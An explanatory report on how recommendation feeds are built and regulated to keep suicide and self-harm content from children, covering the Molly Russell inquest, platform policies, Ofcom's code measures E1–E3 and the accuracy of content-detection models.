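# Safety constraints in recommendation algorithms: how rules against recommending self-harm content are written, built and checked

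## How a recommendation feed works and what a safety rule on it requires

A recommendation feed, such as TikTok's For You page or Instagram's Reels, is a stream of posts or videos that software selects for each user, largely from accounts the user doesn't follow. The software selects items by predicted interest, so it can recommend material on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders to someone who has lingered on such material before. Platform policies and newer laws, such as the UK's Online Safety Act, forbid this to varying degrees, especially when the user is a child. A safety constraint is the part of the system that has to enforce these rules by keeping certain items out of the feed, however well they would otherwise score.

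### The Molly Russell inquest

The subject became widely known through the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in north-west London, in November 2017. An inquest in September 2022 examined what she had looked at online, mainly on Instagram and Pinterest. According to *Molly's Inquest*, a day-by-day account by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family set up, the court heard that Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months. Of these, 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, which is about one in eight, or eleven to twelve a day. Some later press reports give the 2,100 as posts she "saw", but the figure counts only posts she saved, shared or liked, so Instagram showed her at least that many and probably more.

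Andrew Walker, the senior coroner, concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He did not classify the death as suicide. In a BMJ report, *Social media content contributed to teenager's death*, Dyer (2022) noted that no British inquest had previously held social media content partly responsible for a suicide.

In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, the coroner, Walker, found that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances produced "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which Molly had not asked for. Some of the content romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged young people from talking to anyone who might help. Walker thought it likely that the material harmed the mental health of Molly, who was already ill with depression, and contributed to her death "in a more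 than minimal way". He did not separate the effect of the posts Molly had looked for from the effect of those that algorithms had chosen for her.

One exhibit included emails Pinterest had sent Molly, one of which offered ten "depression pins" she might like. The software had treated depression like a hobby and recommended more content about it. Judson Hoffman, a Pinterest executive, told the court that the site had not been safe when Molly used it.

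The coroner sent his report to the government and to Meta (which owns Instagram), Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. He asked the government to consider, among other things, age verification, the use of algorithms to provide content, and an independent regulator. Leigh Day, the law firm that represented the family, explains in *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022) that recipients of such a report must reply within 56 days and, if they propose no action, say why.

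### One request through a feed

When a user opens the app or swipes towards the end of what the phone has already loaded, the app requests more items from the platform's servers. *TGR* (2026), a paper by engineers at the Chinese company Tencent, describes a catalogue of tens to hundreds of millions of items and a limit of some tens of milliseconds for each stage of the selection. An accurate model cannot score the whole catalogue in that time, so platforms narrow it down in steps.

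Candidate retrieval comes first. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on recommender training, lists the usual low-compute methods: collaborative filtering, which finds what people with similar histories watched, and nearest-neighbour search, which finds items whose numerical description lies close to the user's own. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, for example, gathers reels from accounts the user follows and reels similar to those the user recently engaged with, then uses a lightweight model to cut these to about 100. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* keeps about 1,000 videos.

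Ranking then applies more computationally intensive models to the remaining candidates. For each reel, Instagram's models estimate how likely the user is to comment, reshare, follow the author, stop watching within three seconds, or watch for longer than 95% of the people who saw reels of the same length. The system combines such estimates into one relevance score and sorts the reels by it.

At some stage, a filter removes content the platform does not want to recommend. Meta applies its "integrity processes" when it cuts the candidates to 100, before the final scoring. Other systems filter at a different stage, which affects what the filter can catch. Many systems also reorder the sorted list at the end, for instance to vary the subjects.

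The app displays the result and logs the user's reaction, such as a like, a skip, a comment or the number of seconds on screen. These records affect the next request and become training data for the models that made the predictions.

Some companies are now replacing several of these stages with a single generative model, which produces a whole list of items much as a language model produces words. The safety check has so far stayed separate. Tencent installs each new model behind its existing safety filters, as *TGR* describes, and evaluates it with an A/B test, which gives a random share of users the new version and compares them with users on the old one. The main results are changes in clicks, watch time, video views and advertising revenue, such as a gain of up to 1.22% in average watch time.

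### Watch time as a signal

Likes and comments are explicit signals, while watch time, or dwell time, is an implicit one. A feed that plays one video after another records watch time for every video, including those the user doesn't deliberately respond to.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly TikTok's feed responds to watch time. Its automated accounts first searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. Accounts trained on cooking or on sports betting received 89 on-topic videos out of 200, and accounts trained on fitness received 76. Comparison accounts that skipped everything received 17 cooking videos, three on sports betting and three on fitness. None of these accounts liked or followed anything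 in the feed. The initial search was a deliberate signal, so the result does not completely isolate the effect of watch time. But the researchers found that they could not scroll through a feed to inspect it without changing it, because any amount of viewing counted.

Watch time does not show why someone watched. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) examined records from the Chinese video app Kuaishou for some 7,600 users who had pressed "Report" or "Do not recommend" at least once. The share of a video that these users watched had the same distribution whether or not they reported it. When users saw a video twice and reported it only the second time, their average viewing time rose from half a second to almost eleven seconds, perhaps because people look more closely at something before they complain about it. Complaints are also rare, with 60% of these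 users reporting fewer than one video in a thousand.

*SafeScreen* (2026), a proposal for screening videos for vulnerable people, argues that treating longer viewing as a sign of satisfaction is reasonable for general audiences but fails for children and trauma survivors. The Kuaishou data suggest that it is unreliable for general audiences too. This is a serious problem for a user in distress, because the log records eight seconds of viewing the same way whether the user enjoyed the video or could not look away. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, concludes in *Recommender systems and algorithms* that a system that rewards time spent may respond to time spent on harmful material by recommending more of it.

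### Removal, ineligibility and demotion

A platform that decides an item is a problem has several things it can do, and public statements often run them together.

Removal takes an item off the platform for everyone. An item that is ineligible for recommendation stays up, and followers and profile visitors can still find it, but it is kept out of recommended feeds. TikTok, for example, makes anything posted by a user under 16 ineligible for the For You feed. Platforms can also hide an item from one age group, as TikTok does with overtly mature content for users aged 13 to 17. Demotion only lowers the item's score. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes both removal and demotion. The system leaves out posts flagged for breaking the company's standards when it gathers candidates, and later applies processes that "help reduce the distribution of problematic content".

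Removing an item or making it ineligible satisfies a rule that it must not appear in a feed, whenever the system applies the measure to the right item. Demotion doesn't guarantee this, because a demoted item can still outrank others. If the system halves a video's score from 0.8 to 0.4, the video still ranks above a harmless one with a score of 0.3. And if a user's history has filled most of the candidate list with videos on the same subject, halving all their scores doesn't change their relative order, and there may not be enough other candidates to fill the screen.

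### The rule in formal terms

Written out, the promise that a feed will not recommend self-harm content to children looks like this:

> for every protected user *u* and every item *i* in the feed of *u*, harmful(*i*) = 0

Here harmful(*i*) is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it is not. The statement allows no exceptions and contains no averages. But the system cannot observe harmful(*i*). It has a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, which gives each item a risk score *c*(*i*). Engineers choose a threshold *t*, and the running system applies a different rule:

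> drop *i* if *c*(*i*) ≥ *t*

Recall and precision measure how well the classifier works. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. The two can differ considerably. The language model that Kaplan and colleagues used to sort their videos had a precision of 0.966 and a recall of 0.791 on cooking, so its cooking labels were nearly always right, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. That is tolerable for a researcher counting cooking videos, but a self-harm filter with the same recall would let through about 209 of every 1,000 harmful candidates.

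Lowering *t* raises recall but also makes the filter drop more harmless items. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million candidates are harmful, and the filter catches 900 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It therefore drops 9,990 harmless items, so its precision is about 8%, and 100 harmful items remain. The harmless items it drops may well include posts about recovery, which use much the same vocabulary as harmful ones.

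Could a platform set *t* so that the original promise holds with certainty? De Toni and colleagues worked on a near relative of this problem, with "unwanted" meaning that the user had flagged the item. They replaced the absolute rule with a bound on the average: the expected share of unwanted items in a user's recommendations should be at most α. Their method takes *n* users whose reactions are already on record, computes the average share *R* of unwanted items they would have received at a given threshold, and accepts the threshold only if

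> *n*/(*n*+1) × *R* + 1/(*n*+1) ≤ α

The second term allows for what a finite sample may have missed. Even if *R* is zero, the left side is still 1/(*n*+1), so no sample can certify α = 0. With 9,999 users, the best possible guarantee is one item in 10,000. In the paper's experiments, the only way to meet a target of zero was to remove or replace every item in the list. The bound is also an average over users, so a feed can meet it while being clean for almost everybody and bad for a few, which makes it a poor fit for a rule meant to protect each child.

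The formula makes two further simplifications. First, it treats harm as a property of the item alone, whereas eSafety points out that content promoting self-harm is likely to be riskier for someone already unwell. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on conversational recommenders, observes that most safety mechanisms still enforce one global rule and ignore factors such as a user's history of self-harm. Second, the formula tests items one at a time. The binge periods in the Russell findings were runs of material, and some runs may do harm even if each item in them would pass.

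### Stated rule, enforced rule and observed exposure

A claim about a feed's safety can refer to the stated rule, the enforced rule or observed exposure, and any two of these can differ. The stated rule is what a policy or law forbids the feed to show. The enforced rule is the condition that the running system applies. Observed exposure is what users actually receive, as measured.

A platform can keep a safety rule in place while failing to enforce it. Meta had promised not to promote content that glorifies suicide or eating disorders to teenagers. In September 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported internal documents in which safety employees warned that the company had failed to maintain its automated detection of such material, and so could not reliably keep the promise. Even when detection works, the filter that should keep flagged content out of recommendations can fail. CBS News' *Meta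 apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* reports that in February 2025 users found gory videos in their Reels feeds, some already carrying a "sensitive content" label. Meta said that an error had let through content that "should not have been recommended".

A filter can work as designed and still leave a lot of unsuitable content in the feed. Meta researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, then manually sampled what Instagram had shown them. *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Deccan Chronicle article carrying a Reuters report on the study, says that eating disorder adjacent content made up 10.5% of what teenagers saw if they often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and 3.3% of what other teenagers saw. The researchers could not tell whether the posts made teenagers feel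 worse, since unhappy teenagers may seek such posts out. Meta's screening tools, which were built to catch violations of its rules, missed 98.5% of the content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers.

At the inquest into Molly Russell's death, Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, conceded that two of the posts shown in court would have broken Instagram's policies. Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022) records that she considered the vast majority of what Molly had viewed to be safe. The coroner's expert, Navin Venugopal, had seen the same material and told the court it was not safe for her. By Lagone's assessment, Molly would still have seen nearly all of it even if Instagram had enforced its policy perfectly.

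*Suicide and self-harm content recommended 'at industrial scale' by TikTok and Instagram* (Luck, August 2025) reported tests by the Molly Rose Foundation on accounts registered to a 15-year-old girl that had engaged with posts on suicide, self-harm and depression. The foundation judged 97% of the recommended videos it watched on Instagram Reels to be harmful, and 96% on TikTok. Meta objected to the "limited methodology" and said that it acts on 99% of the content it removes for encouraging suicide and self-injury before anyone reports it. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because Meta's covers posts its systems had found, while the foundation's covers videos still in the feed.

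## How the rule is written in platform policies and in law

At the inquest into Molly Russell's death, Elizabeth Lagone judged the posts against Instagram's written policy and found most of them acceptable under it. The wording of a policy determines what the detectors and filters have to look for. TikTok, Meta and YouTube now agree fairly closely on what to take down, but they differ more on material that stays up, especially on whether a feed may recommend it. The UK also has a legal code of practice for services that children use, and its main rule on feeds covers content that a platform only suspects is harmful.

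### What the platforms remove, restrict and allow

Under its *Suicide, self-harm, and eating disorders policy*, YouTube removes videos that promote or glorify any of the three, give instructions for them or show graphic images of self-harm, along with anything on these subjects aimed at minors. It also removes suicide notes and footage of attempts or rescues if they lack sufficient context. The same rules apply to comments, live streams and links to other sites. A first violation usually brings a warning, and YouTube may close a channel after three strikes within 90 days.

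YouTube allows people to talk about their own depression, self-harm or eating disorder, and advises them to concentrate on recovery and leave out methods. It may allow, age-restrict or remove a documentary, a scripted drama or a detailed discussion of methods, or add a panel of crisis resources. YouTube's *An updated approach to eating disorder-related content* gives the example of a recovery story in which the creator describes past disordered eating. YouTube may age-restrict such a video. The policy sets no separate standard for recommendation, so its text allows the feed to suggest any video that stays up without an age restriction.

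In guidelines that took effect in May 2024, TikTok (2024) banned showing, promoting or sharing plans for suicide or self-harm, but invited people to discuss "emotionally complex topics in a supportive way". The guidelines also banned extreme dieting and similar behaviour that posed a significant and immediate risk to health. They allowed content promoting rapid weight loss that might do harm over the long term, but only for adults and outside the For You feed.

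TikTok's 2024 eligibility standards for the feed covered expressions of hopelessness and sad quotes as well as encouragement of self-harm. TikTok had decided that such posts needed limits in a recommended feed, even though a lyric about despair doesn't promote self-harm. In September 2025 the company replaced the 2024 guidelines with a revised text, which kept the ban on showing or promoting suicide and self-harm. The 2024 standards are therefore the right ones for judging earlier tests of TikTok's feed.

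Meta's Community Standards govern what may stay on Facebook and Instagram. They prohibit content that encourages or celebrates suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, but let people talk about their own experience and recovery. Meta's much stricter Recommendation Guidelines govern what the apps may suggest from accounts a user doesn't follow. They rule out posts that merely discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, and posts that depict or trivialise themes of death or depression. In January 2024 Meta said it would also hide posts about a person's struggle with self-harm from teenagers, even if they followed that person.

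As written, Meta's rule for recommendations is the broadest of the three. Instagram allows users to post recovery stories, but Reels should not recommend them to people from accounts they don't follow. The Molly Rose Foundation's 2025 results for Reels are therefore harder to explain by a narrow policy alone.

### The duty in the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act defines suicide content as content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for suicide", and uses the same three verbs for self-harm and eating disorders. Together with pornography, these make up primary priority content, the category from which the law protects children most. These definitions resemble the platforms' removal rules and are much narrower than Meta's recommendation guidelines.

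Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, explains the duty in *Protecting Children from Harms Online* (2025). If children are likely to use a service, its provider must run "proportionate systems and processes" that are meant to keep primary priority content away from all under-18s, whatever their age. In March 2026, Ofcom (2026) put it more strongly and said the Act is clear that such material "must not be made available at all to under 18s". The two statements differ because a proportionate system designed to prevent something can still sometimes fail.

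Most providers will look to Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* to find out what a proportionate system is. A provider doesn't have to adopt the recommended measures, but the Act treats one that does as having complied with the corresponding duties. A provider that uses its own methods must record how they meet the duties and how it has taken account of free expression and privacy. The exact wording of the measures therefore determines what a company can do to be legally safe.

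### Measure E1

The code has three measures on recommender systems, labelled PCU E1, E2 and E3. E1 covers self-harm content. It applies to services that are at medium or high risk of at least one kind of primary priority content and have a recommender in a part of the service that children can access. It excludes recommenders that only answer search queries and those that suggest accounts or groups to follow.

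Under the measure, a provider should design and operate its recommender to keep content "indicated potentially to be primary priority content" out of protected users' feeds. The provider uses "relevant available information" to judge which content fits that description. The code breaks this into three steps.

The provider first identifies what information it has. Ofcom defines this as information reasonably available from running the service, such as tags and labels on a post, whether moderators have judged other posts by the same user harmful, users' reports, negative feedback, and signals from technology the service already uses. Next, the provider designs the recommender to take "appropriate account" of that information. Finally, it makes sure the running system keeps the indicated items out. This last step matters because a platform can have a label and a filter and still recommend the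 labelled item, as Instagram did in February 2025.

E1 protects every UK user unless "highly effective age assurance", an age check that meets Ofcom's criteria, has shown that they are an adult. E1 therefore treats a 40-year-old who has never taken such a check as a child.

If moderators review a filtered item and decide that it isn't primary priority content, E1 stops applying to it and the recommender may treat it like any other post. E1 sets no deadline for that review.

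In the notation used earlier for the promise and the filter, the measure comes to this:

> exclude *i* from the feed of *u* if indicated(*i*, *I*) = 1 and cleared(*i*) = 0, unless *u* is a verified adult

Here *I* is the information reasonably available to the provider. The term indicated(*i*, *I*) is 1 if that information suggests the item may be primary priority content, and cleared(*i*) is 1 once moderators have found that it is not. E1 no longer includes the term harmful(*i*), which the original promise depended on. It is a duty about how the provider designs and runs its system to deal with suspected content, and it sets no limit on how many harmful items children may see.

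A provider that complies with E1 can expose children to more harmful videos than one that does not. Suppose 1,000 harmful videos are among the candidates for children's feeds, and one provider has information indicating that 700 of them are harmful. If its filter withholds all 700, it complies with E1, but the other 300 can still appear. A second provider has information indicating that 950 are harmful, but its filter lets 50 of those through. The second provider falls short of E1, although only 100 harmful videos can appear in its feeds.

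The word "reasonably" limits this somewhat. A large platform could hardly ignore its users' reports and then claim that nothing had indicated a problem, and other parts of the code require it to have a moderation function with performance targets. But if a new account uploads an untagged video that nobody has reported, and the service's technology produces no signal about it, there is no information to trigger E1.

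### Precaution without a prescribed detector

The drafting is nonetheless precautionary, because E1 applies to content that is only suspected of being a violation. If a provider acted only on confirmed violations, an item would stay in circulation until a moderator reached it, and a popular video can collect many views in that time. The day after Ofcom published its final version, Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes* that tighter measures for recommender systems were one major change from the draft, and that platforms would have to do more than protect children from content they had already flagged.

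The word "potentially" implies that little suspicion is enough, but the code doesn't specify a probability, so the provider still chooses the threshold *t*. One company might withhold everything with a risk score above 0.2 and another everything above 0.8, and both could argue that they had taken appropriate account of what they knew.

In E1, Ofcom also expressly does not recommend "any specific kind of proactive technology", meaning tools that look for harmful content without waiting for a report, and it does not recommend using such tools on private messages. This leaves a gap in the precautionary approach. E1 recommends that a platform act early on a signal, but not that it look for one. It may also weaken the incentive to look, because each new detector adds to the information the platform must act on.

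The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), an uncorrected transcript of evidence, includes an argument for leaving the method open. The former minister Jeremy Wright defended the Act's reliance on a general duty of care, arguing that a list of dos and don'ts for platforms goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, was more critical of how Ofcom has used this freedom. He objected that Ofcom says platforms have no obligation to scan proactively for illegal content, although the Act gives them a duty to prevent access to it. E1 raises the same question about content that is legal but harmful to children. Wright's argument is a good reason not to name a particular classifier in a code, but a weaker reason not to set a target for recall, the share of harmful material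 a system catches, because that target would still apply if the technology changed.

### Measures E2 and E3

E2 covers priority content, a less strictly controlled category that includes violent material, abuse and dangerous stunts. It also covers "non-designated" content, which the Act doesn't list but which presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. The provider can exclude suspected items from children's feeds or, unlike under E1, demote them to "a low degree of prominence". It should take account of the risks to different age groups. A demoted item can still reach the screen, as the earlier example of halved scores showed, so a provider relying on demotion has to show that the reduction is large enough to count as low prominence.

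Under E3, large services (more than 7 million monthly UK users) should let children give negative feedback on a recommended item if the service is at medium or high risk of at least two kinds of harmful content. The item must then disappear from that child's feed, and the recommender should make similar items less likely to appear. Other users can't see who gave the feedback or how often people have given it.

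That feedback also counts as available information under E1, so one child's complaint can help protect others. But it comes after at least one child has seen the item, and it is likely to be sparse, as complaints were in the Kuaishou records.

### The code in force and the pending amendments

The code came into force on 25 July 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications implements Protection of Children Code of Practice*). Ofcom has since prepared a consolidated draft. Its only amendments concern two measures on crisis response, so the wording of E1, E2 and E3 is unchanged.

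In June 2025 Ofcom also opened a consultation on additional safety measures. The resulting changes went before Parliament on 16 November 2026. *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026), from DCMS, the government department responsible, lists amendments to four existing codes, including the children's code, and a new code on technology for finding unknown illegal content. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, told Parliament that either House can object within 40 days. If neither does, Ofcom may issue the amended codes, which take effect 21 days later. As of early December 2026, they are therefore still drafts.

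The main change for feeds that Murray describes is a measure to protect children from suspected illegal content while a platform assesses it. This extends E1's approach of acting on suspicion to another class of material. The new recommendations on detection technology cover child sexual abuse images and terrorist content. Ofcom intends to consult in spring 2027 on whether such technology should cover more kinds of harm, so for now platforms still choose their own detectors for self-harm content.

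### Three items under the wording

The texts are easier to compare when applied to particular posts. The three below are invented.

A 19-year-old posts a weekly video diary about recovering from self-harm. In one video, she mentions a relapse without saying what she did, and talks about what has helped since. YouTube and TikTok allow the video because she is sharing her experience in a supportive way. Meta allows it too, but its Recommendation Guidelines make it ineligible for recommendation because it discusses self-harm.

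The Act may restrict the diary even though it doesn't encourage or promote self-harm or give instructions for it. Ofcom warns that some recovery content meets the legal definition even if the person sharing it means no harm. People who post it may be unwell and have little expertise, and a harmless post can attract comments that describe methods. The diary's tags name the subject, and perhaps a few worried viewers have reported it. That could be enough to "indicate" potential primary priority content, in which case under E1 the platform keeps it out of children's feeds until a moderator clears it. The comments may still change after that, and the next week's video has to be assessed separately.

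Research suggests that survivors' accounts and recovery stories can help some viewers and harm others. In the law article *Online Suicide and Self-harming Communications*, Fenwick (2026) cites work linking survivors' accounts with fewer attempts, provided the accounts give no practical or emotional support to people actively contemplating self-harm. Fenwick also warns that recovery stories which benefit adults and more mature children may harm less mature children. A single decision about a video can't account for both findings, because its effect depends partly on who is watching.

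A post shows a melancholy quote, that nothing will ever get better, in white text on a dark background over a slow song. It doesn't mention self-harm and breaks none of YouTube's bans. TikTok's eligibility standards would have covered it in 2024, and Meta's Recommendation Guidelines probably cover it as a depiction of depression.

On its own, the quote doesn't meet the legal definition of suicide or self-harm content either. But Ofcom tells providers to consider coded terms, emojis, sounds, comments and the community in which someone shared a post, because these can turn an innocuous image into harmful content. Without such context, E1 doesn't apply. E2 might apply if the provider's own risk assessment has identified content about hopelessness as a non-designated harm, in which case the provider would only need to give the post low prominence.

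Seeing a hundred such quotes in a row, as in the binge periods the coroner described, is different from seeing one. The Act's duty to prevent children from encountering harmful content covers only risks that come from the nature of the content, "rather than the fact of its dissemination", in the words of the Ofcom code. A more general duty to manage risks in the design of the service could still cover repetition, but E1 and E2 apply to items one by one.

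All three platforms ban a video in which a speaker tells viewers that hurting themselves will make them feel better and urges them to try it. The video is primary priority content on any reading, and it may also be a crime, since the Act created an offence of encouraging serious self-harm. Ofcom's *New priority offences* confirms that the codes on illegal content will apply existing measures to self-harm where relevant, as they do to other illegal harms. If a provider has reasonable grounds to infer that the video is illegal, it should apply the stronger duties on illegal content, which also protect adults.

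The stated rule is clear, but the video is hard to identify. If the speaker uses coded language and the account is new, the platform may have no information indicating what the video is, and the recommender can show it without violating E1. The measure applies from the first signal until the moderators decide. Once they confirm what the video is, the platform removes it and E1 is no longer needed.

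Fenwick also argues that Ofcom's guidance gives most weight to graphic text and images that normalise suicide, whereas posts in which people set out a specific plan have the strongest association with an attempt. Fenwick further criticises the guidance for treating comments and reposts that pass on practical information or slogans about self-harm only as violations, not as chances to offer help. This second criticism goes a little too far, because a separate measure in the code asks large services at risk of such content to direct children who post it to appropriate support.

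### The free-expression objection

Critics of the Act complain that it leads platforms to remove or restrict too much lawful speech. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, explains that part of this complaint rests on the legal principle that people subject to a law should be able to predict what it requires. The principle applies to users as well as platforms, because a platform that restricts a post to meet its duties under the Act engages the user's right to free expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

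E1 can be criticised on this ground. The woman with the recovery diary can see from the definition of self-harm content that her video doesn't meet it, but she can't know whether her tags, choice of music and a handful of reports will together indicate that it potentially does. Children lose the recommendation, and so do adults who haven't passed an age check. A provider risks a penalty if it shows too much and usually hears little from the public if it shows too little, so it has reason to set a low threshold for withholding content.

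E1 restricts much less than removal does. The diary stays on the platform, where followers can visit it, people can search for it, and the recommender can still suggest it to verified adults. A right to speak doesn't obviously include a right to have software recommend one's video to strangers aged 13. Platforms have a separate duty to have particular regard to free expression, and the code counts age checks, moderation standards and complaints procedures as safeguards for it. Wrongly withholding a diary is also a less serious error than wrongly passing a video that encourages self-harm, because the diary's author loses some viewers only until a moderator clears it, while the harm from the video may be permanent.

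This reply is strong where the suspicion is brief and someone checks it. It is weaker for creators who post only about recovery, because they may trigger the same signals every week and never learn why their audience has shrunk. The code's safeguards for E2 include content appeals, in which a user challenges a decision that a post is harmful to children. Its safeguards for E1 include appeals against a wrong assessment of age but, oddly, not content appeals. This is probably because E2 also covers posts that moderators have already judged harmful, whereas E1 applies on suspicion alone. A creator whose video is under suspicion may therefore have no decision to appeal against.

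## How self-harm content is detected

Under measure E1, a platform must act on information suggesting that a video may be harmful. Most of that information comes from software that checks uploads, and the rest comes from moderators and users. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, describes how the company uses these sources together.

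### From upload to label

Before TikTok publishes a video, automated systems check whether it breaks the rules, whether the For You feed may recommend it and whether it needs an age restriction. Vision models search the picture for prohibited objects, audio models check the soundtrack, and text models compare the caption with lists of keywords and their variants. Other language models assess words whose meaning depends on context. For on-screen text, software must first recognise the letters in the picture.

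The systems also compare the clip with material TikTok has dealt with before. A bank of audio clips helps them recognise a soundtrack even if someone has altered it, and similarity detection finds copies and near-copies of videos that broke the rules. Matching only works if the platform has already found the original, so for new clips TikTok has to rely on classifiers, which estimate how likely a clip is to be harmful.

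TikTok says its systems remove the clip if they are highly confident that it breaks the rules, and send it to a moderator if they find a possible violation. Otherwise, TikTok publishes it. This amounts to two thresholds on the risk score *c*(*i*), a high one for automatic removal and a lower one for human review. TikTok reserves automatic removal for clear-cut violations such as nudity. Whether self-harm content breaks the rules often depends on context, so such content probably goes to moderators more often.

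In a 2024 report to Singapore's media regulator, TikTok said that its recommender selects from videos that have gone through moderation, including the check on eligibility for the feed. A clip with a low score goes through only the automated check, so the feed can recommend it as soon as TikTok publishes it, before anyone at the company has looked at it. If a clip goes to a moderator first, TikTok publishes it only if the moderator finds no violation.

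Two later checks can catch a video that the software passed. The first is a user report, which is a weak signal by itself. In the year to March 2024, TikTok evaluated 740,801 videos that users in Singapore had reported and removed 49,559 of them, or about one in 15. It may have restricted some of the others.

The second is a review of popular videos. TikTok may send a video back to moderators once it has many views, partly to make sure that it suits a broad audience. By then many people have seen it, and a video recommended mainly to a few thousand distressed teenagers may never get enough views to trigger the review.

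### How accurate the detectors are

TikTok has started using large language models for this work, including versions that process pictures, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions tests of more advanced AI for enforcement. Researchers have tested similar language models on suicide and self-harm content, though mostly versions that are now several generations old.

Park, Baik and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, gathered 43,244 Korean posts and had medical experts label 452 of them for potential harm to readers. GPT-4 scored 77 out of 100 at separating illegal or harmful posts from the rest, and 66 at identifying the illegal ones. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are low if either is low. Giving the older GPT-3.5 full descriptions of each category instead of just its name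 raised its recall on harmful posts from 66% to 87%. A vaguely written policy can therefore weaken detection as well as confuse users.

Video is also difficult for general models. For *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) asked native speakers of French, Italian and Swedish to label 300 TikTok videos for 13 kinds of harm, including self-harm. The best of four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received eight still frames, the caption and a transcript of each video. Its agreement with the annotators was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it did better on Italian videos than on French or Swedish ones. Without the frames, agreement fell to 0.17. Saffari and Pierri conclude that such a model can't yet replace human annotators on borderline cases. The annotators were graduate students applying TikTok's public guidelines,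 and professional moderators might have labelled some videos differently.

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, used the small model GPT-4o mini to sort TikTok's mental health videos. On a sample of 100 videos labelled by one person, it reached an F1 score of 65% for potentially harmful content. Its F1 score for recognising that a video was about mental health at all was 77% when it was given screenshots, a written description of the picture, on-screen text, captions and hashtags, but only 36% when it was given just captions and hashtags.

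Training a model on the specific task can greatly improve detection. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of harmful teen videos on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai, compared general models with ones trained on labelled examples. Without such training, Claude Opus 4.1 had 90% precision but only 31% recall. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, reached 96% precision and 92% recall after training. The videos covered more than self-harm, so these figures can't be applied directly to a self-harm filter. But platforms have large stores of past moderation decisions to train on, so their own detectors may perform more like the trained model than the general ones.

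### Why some posts are hard to classify

The literal meaning of an ironic post differs from what its author intends. In *FigSIM*, Chen, Carrotte and colleagues (2026) ran moderation tools from OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta on 1,049 memes from a Reddit community devoted to suicide memes. Of these, 903 used irony, metaphor or wordplay. Depending on the tool, 43% to 66% of the memes that referred to suicide attempts received a self-harm flag, as did 14% to 30% of those that annotators had placed at the lowest level, with no suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

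The annotators labelled the severity of what a meme expressed, not whether it was harmful, so these percentages aren't error rates. Dark humour can help someone cope, and it can also hide distress or upset a viewer. But Microsoft's tool tended to give figurative memes lower risk scores than literal ones of the same severity, which suggests that a joke can make serious content harder to detect.

Recovery talk is hard to classify because it shares so much vocabulary with harmful content. A keyword list can find a video about self-harm, but it can't distinguish encouragement from a speaker's account of how they stopped. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset of indirect language about self-harm, therefore separates harmless figures of speech, general distress, self-injury without a wish to die, and suicidal intent. *Triaging Casual From Critical* (Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar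 distinction in the private Instagram conversations of people aged 13 to 21.

Park and colleagues point out that most earlier research predicted the suicide risk of the person writing a post, whereas a moderation system needs to predict the post's effect on readers. These can differ, because a plea for help from someone in serious danger may harm nobody, and posts that encourage self-harm may come from people who are in no danger themselves. A platform that uses the same score for both purposes may hide posts from people who need support while recommending content that puts others at risk.

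Some videos contain almost no words. *Beyond the Explicit* (2026), which presents a collection of 7,110 short videos, argues that detectors built for explicit material often miss harm that comes from the story, the mood or the combination of picture and sound. Park and colleagues measured how much the image contributed to detection in 113 of the Korean posts that included one. GPT-4 caught 76% of harmful posts when given no information about the image, 82% when given a description it had written itself, and 95% when a person had corrected the description. Giving it the image without a description let it catch 91%, but also made it overrate the harm in ambiguous pictures.

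Slang changes, partly because users want to avoid moderation, so a detector's recall can fall even if its software doesn't change. Park and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the Korean posts in their benchmark into English, and it mistranslated some abbreviations and slang. GPT-4's recall on illegal posts was 62% in Korean and 32% in the translated version. The researchers also dropped 14 items, mostly about games and comics, because none of the annotators could understand them. A platform can't exclude such posts, so its detectors have to process cases that the benchmark doesn't include.

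### Rare content and the choice of threshold

Harmful videos make up a small share of uploads, which limits how precise a filter can be. In the invented example from the first section, 1,000 of a million videos were harmful. The filter caught 900 of them but also flagged 1% of the harmless videos, or 9,990, so only about 8% of its flags were right.

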